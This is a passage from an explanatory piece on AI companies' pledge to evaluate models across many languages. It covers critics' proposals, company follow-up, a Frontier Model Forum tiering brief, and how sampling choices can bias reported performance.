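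Bhatia and colleagues still regard the pledge on testing as a massive step forward, because it recognises that current tests miss much of how people use languages around the world, but they warn that it could become a "mere box-checking exercise". To prevent that, they want local experts and speakers to help design and run the tests, evaluators to be independent of the companies, and detailed results to be published regularly. They also want companies to tell the communities they consulted what has improved. These proposals would make each test much better. They give less guidance on which languages to test, so a company could follow all of them in three large languages and learn little about the rest.

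There is little public evidence of what companies have done since. According to The Asia Group, Anthropic announced around the time of the summit that it was developing locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations: Karya, which pays people to produce language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which makes software for courts. This is human-centred selection, since the partners' work determines what to test. Microsoft's researchers in India cite the pledge in their audit of benchmarks. The audit is useful groundwork, but it does not test a model in any new language.

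The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the signatories, came closest to explaining how companies should choose languages. Its July 2026 brief cites the commitments and suggests three tiers. Companies would test most thoroughly in high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse AI, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources. Other languages would get basic coverage. Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety testing and some research funding.

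The tiers are a sensible way to divide limited effort, and they combine statistical and practical criteria. The criteria omit consent and speakers' wishes, although the brief does call for tests written by native speakers. The tiers are also used both to estimate performance and to decide where to invest. If a company chooses its top tier partly for large populations and plentiful resources, the average score there will overstate how well its model works in other languages, as a convenience sample would. Adding a small random sample of languages from the lower tiers, and reporting its results separately, would give a fairer estimate.

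The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an earlier international agreement on advanced AI. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. A company could make its report informative without revealing the test questions by stating which languages it considered, which it left out and why, and who judged the answers.
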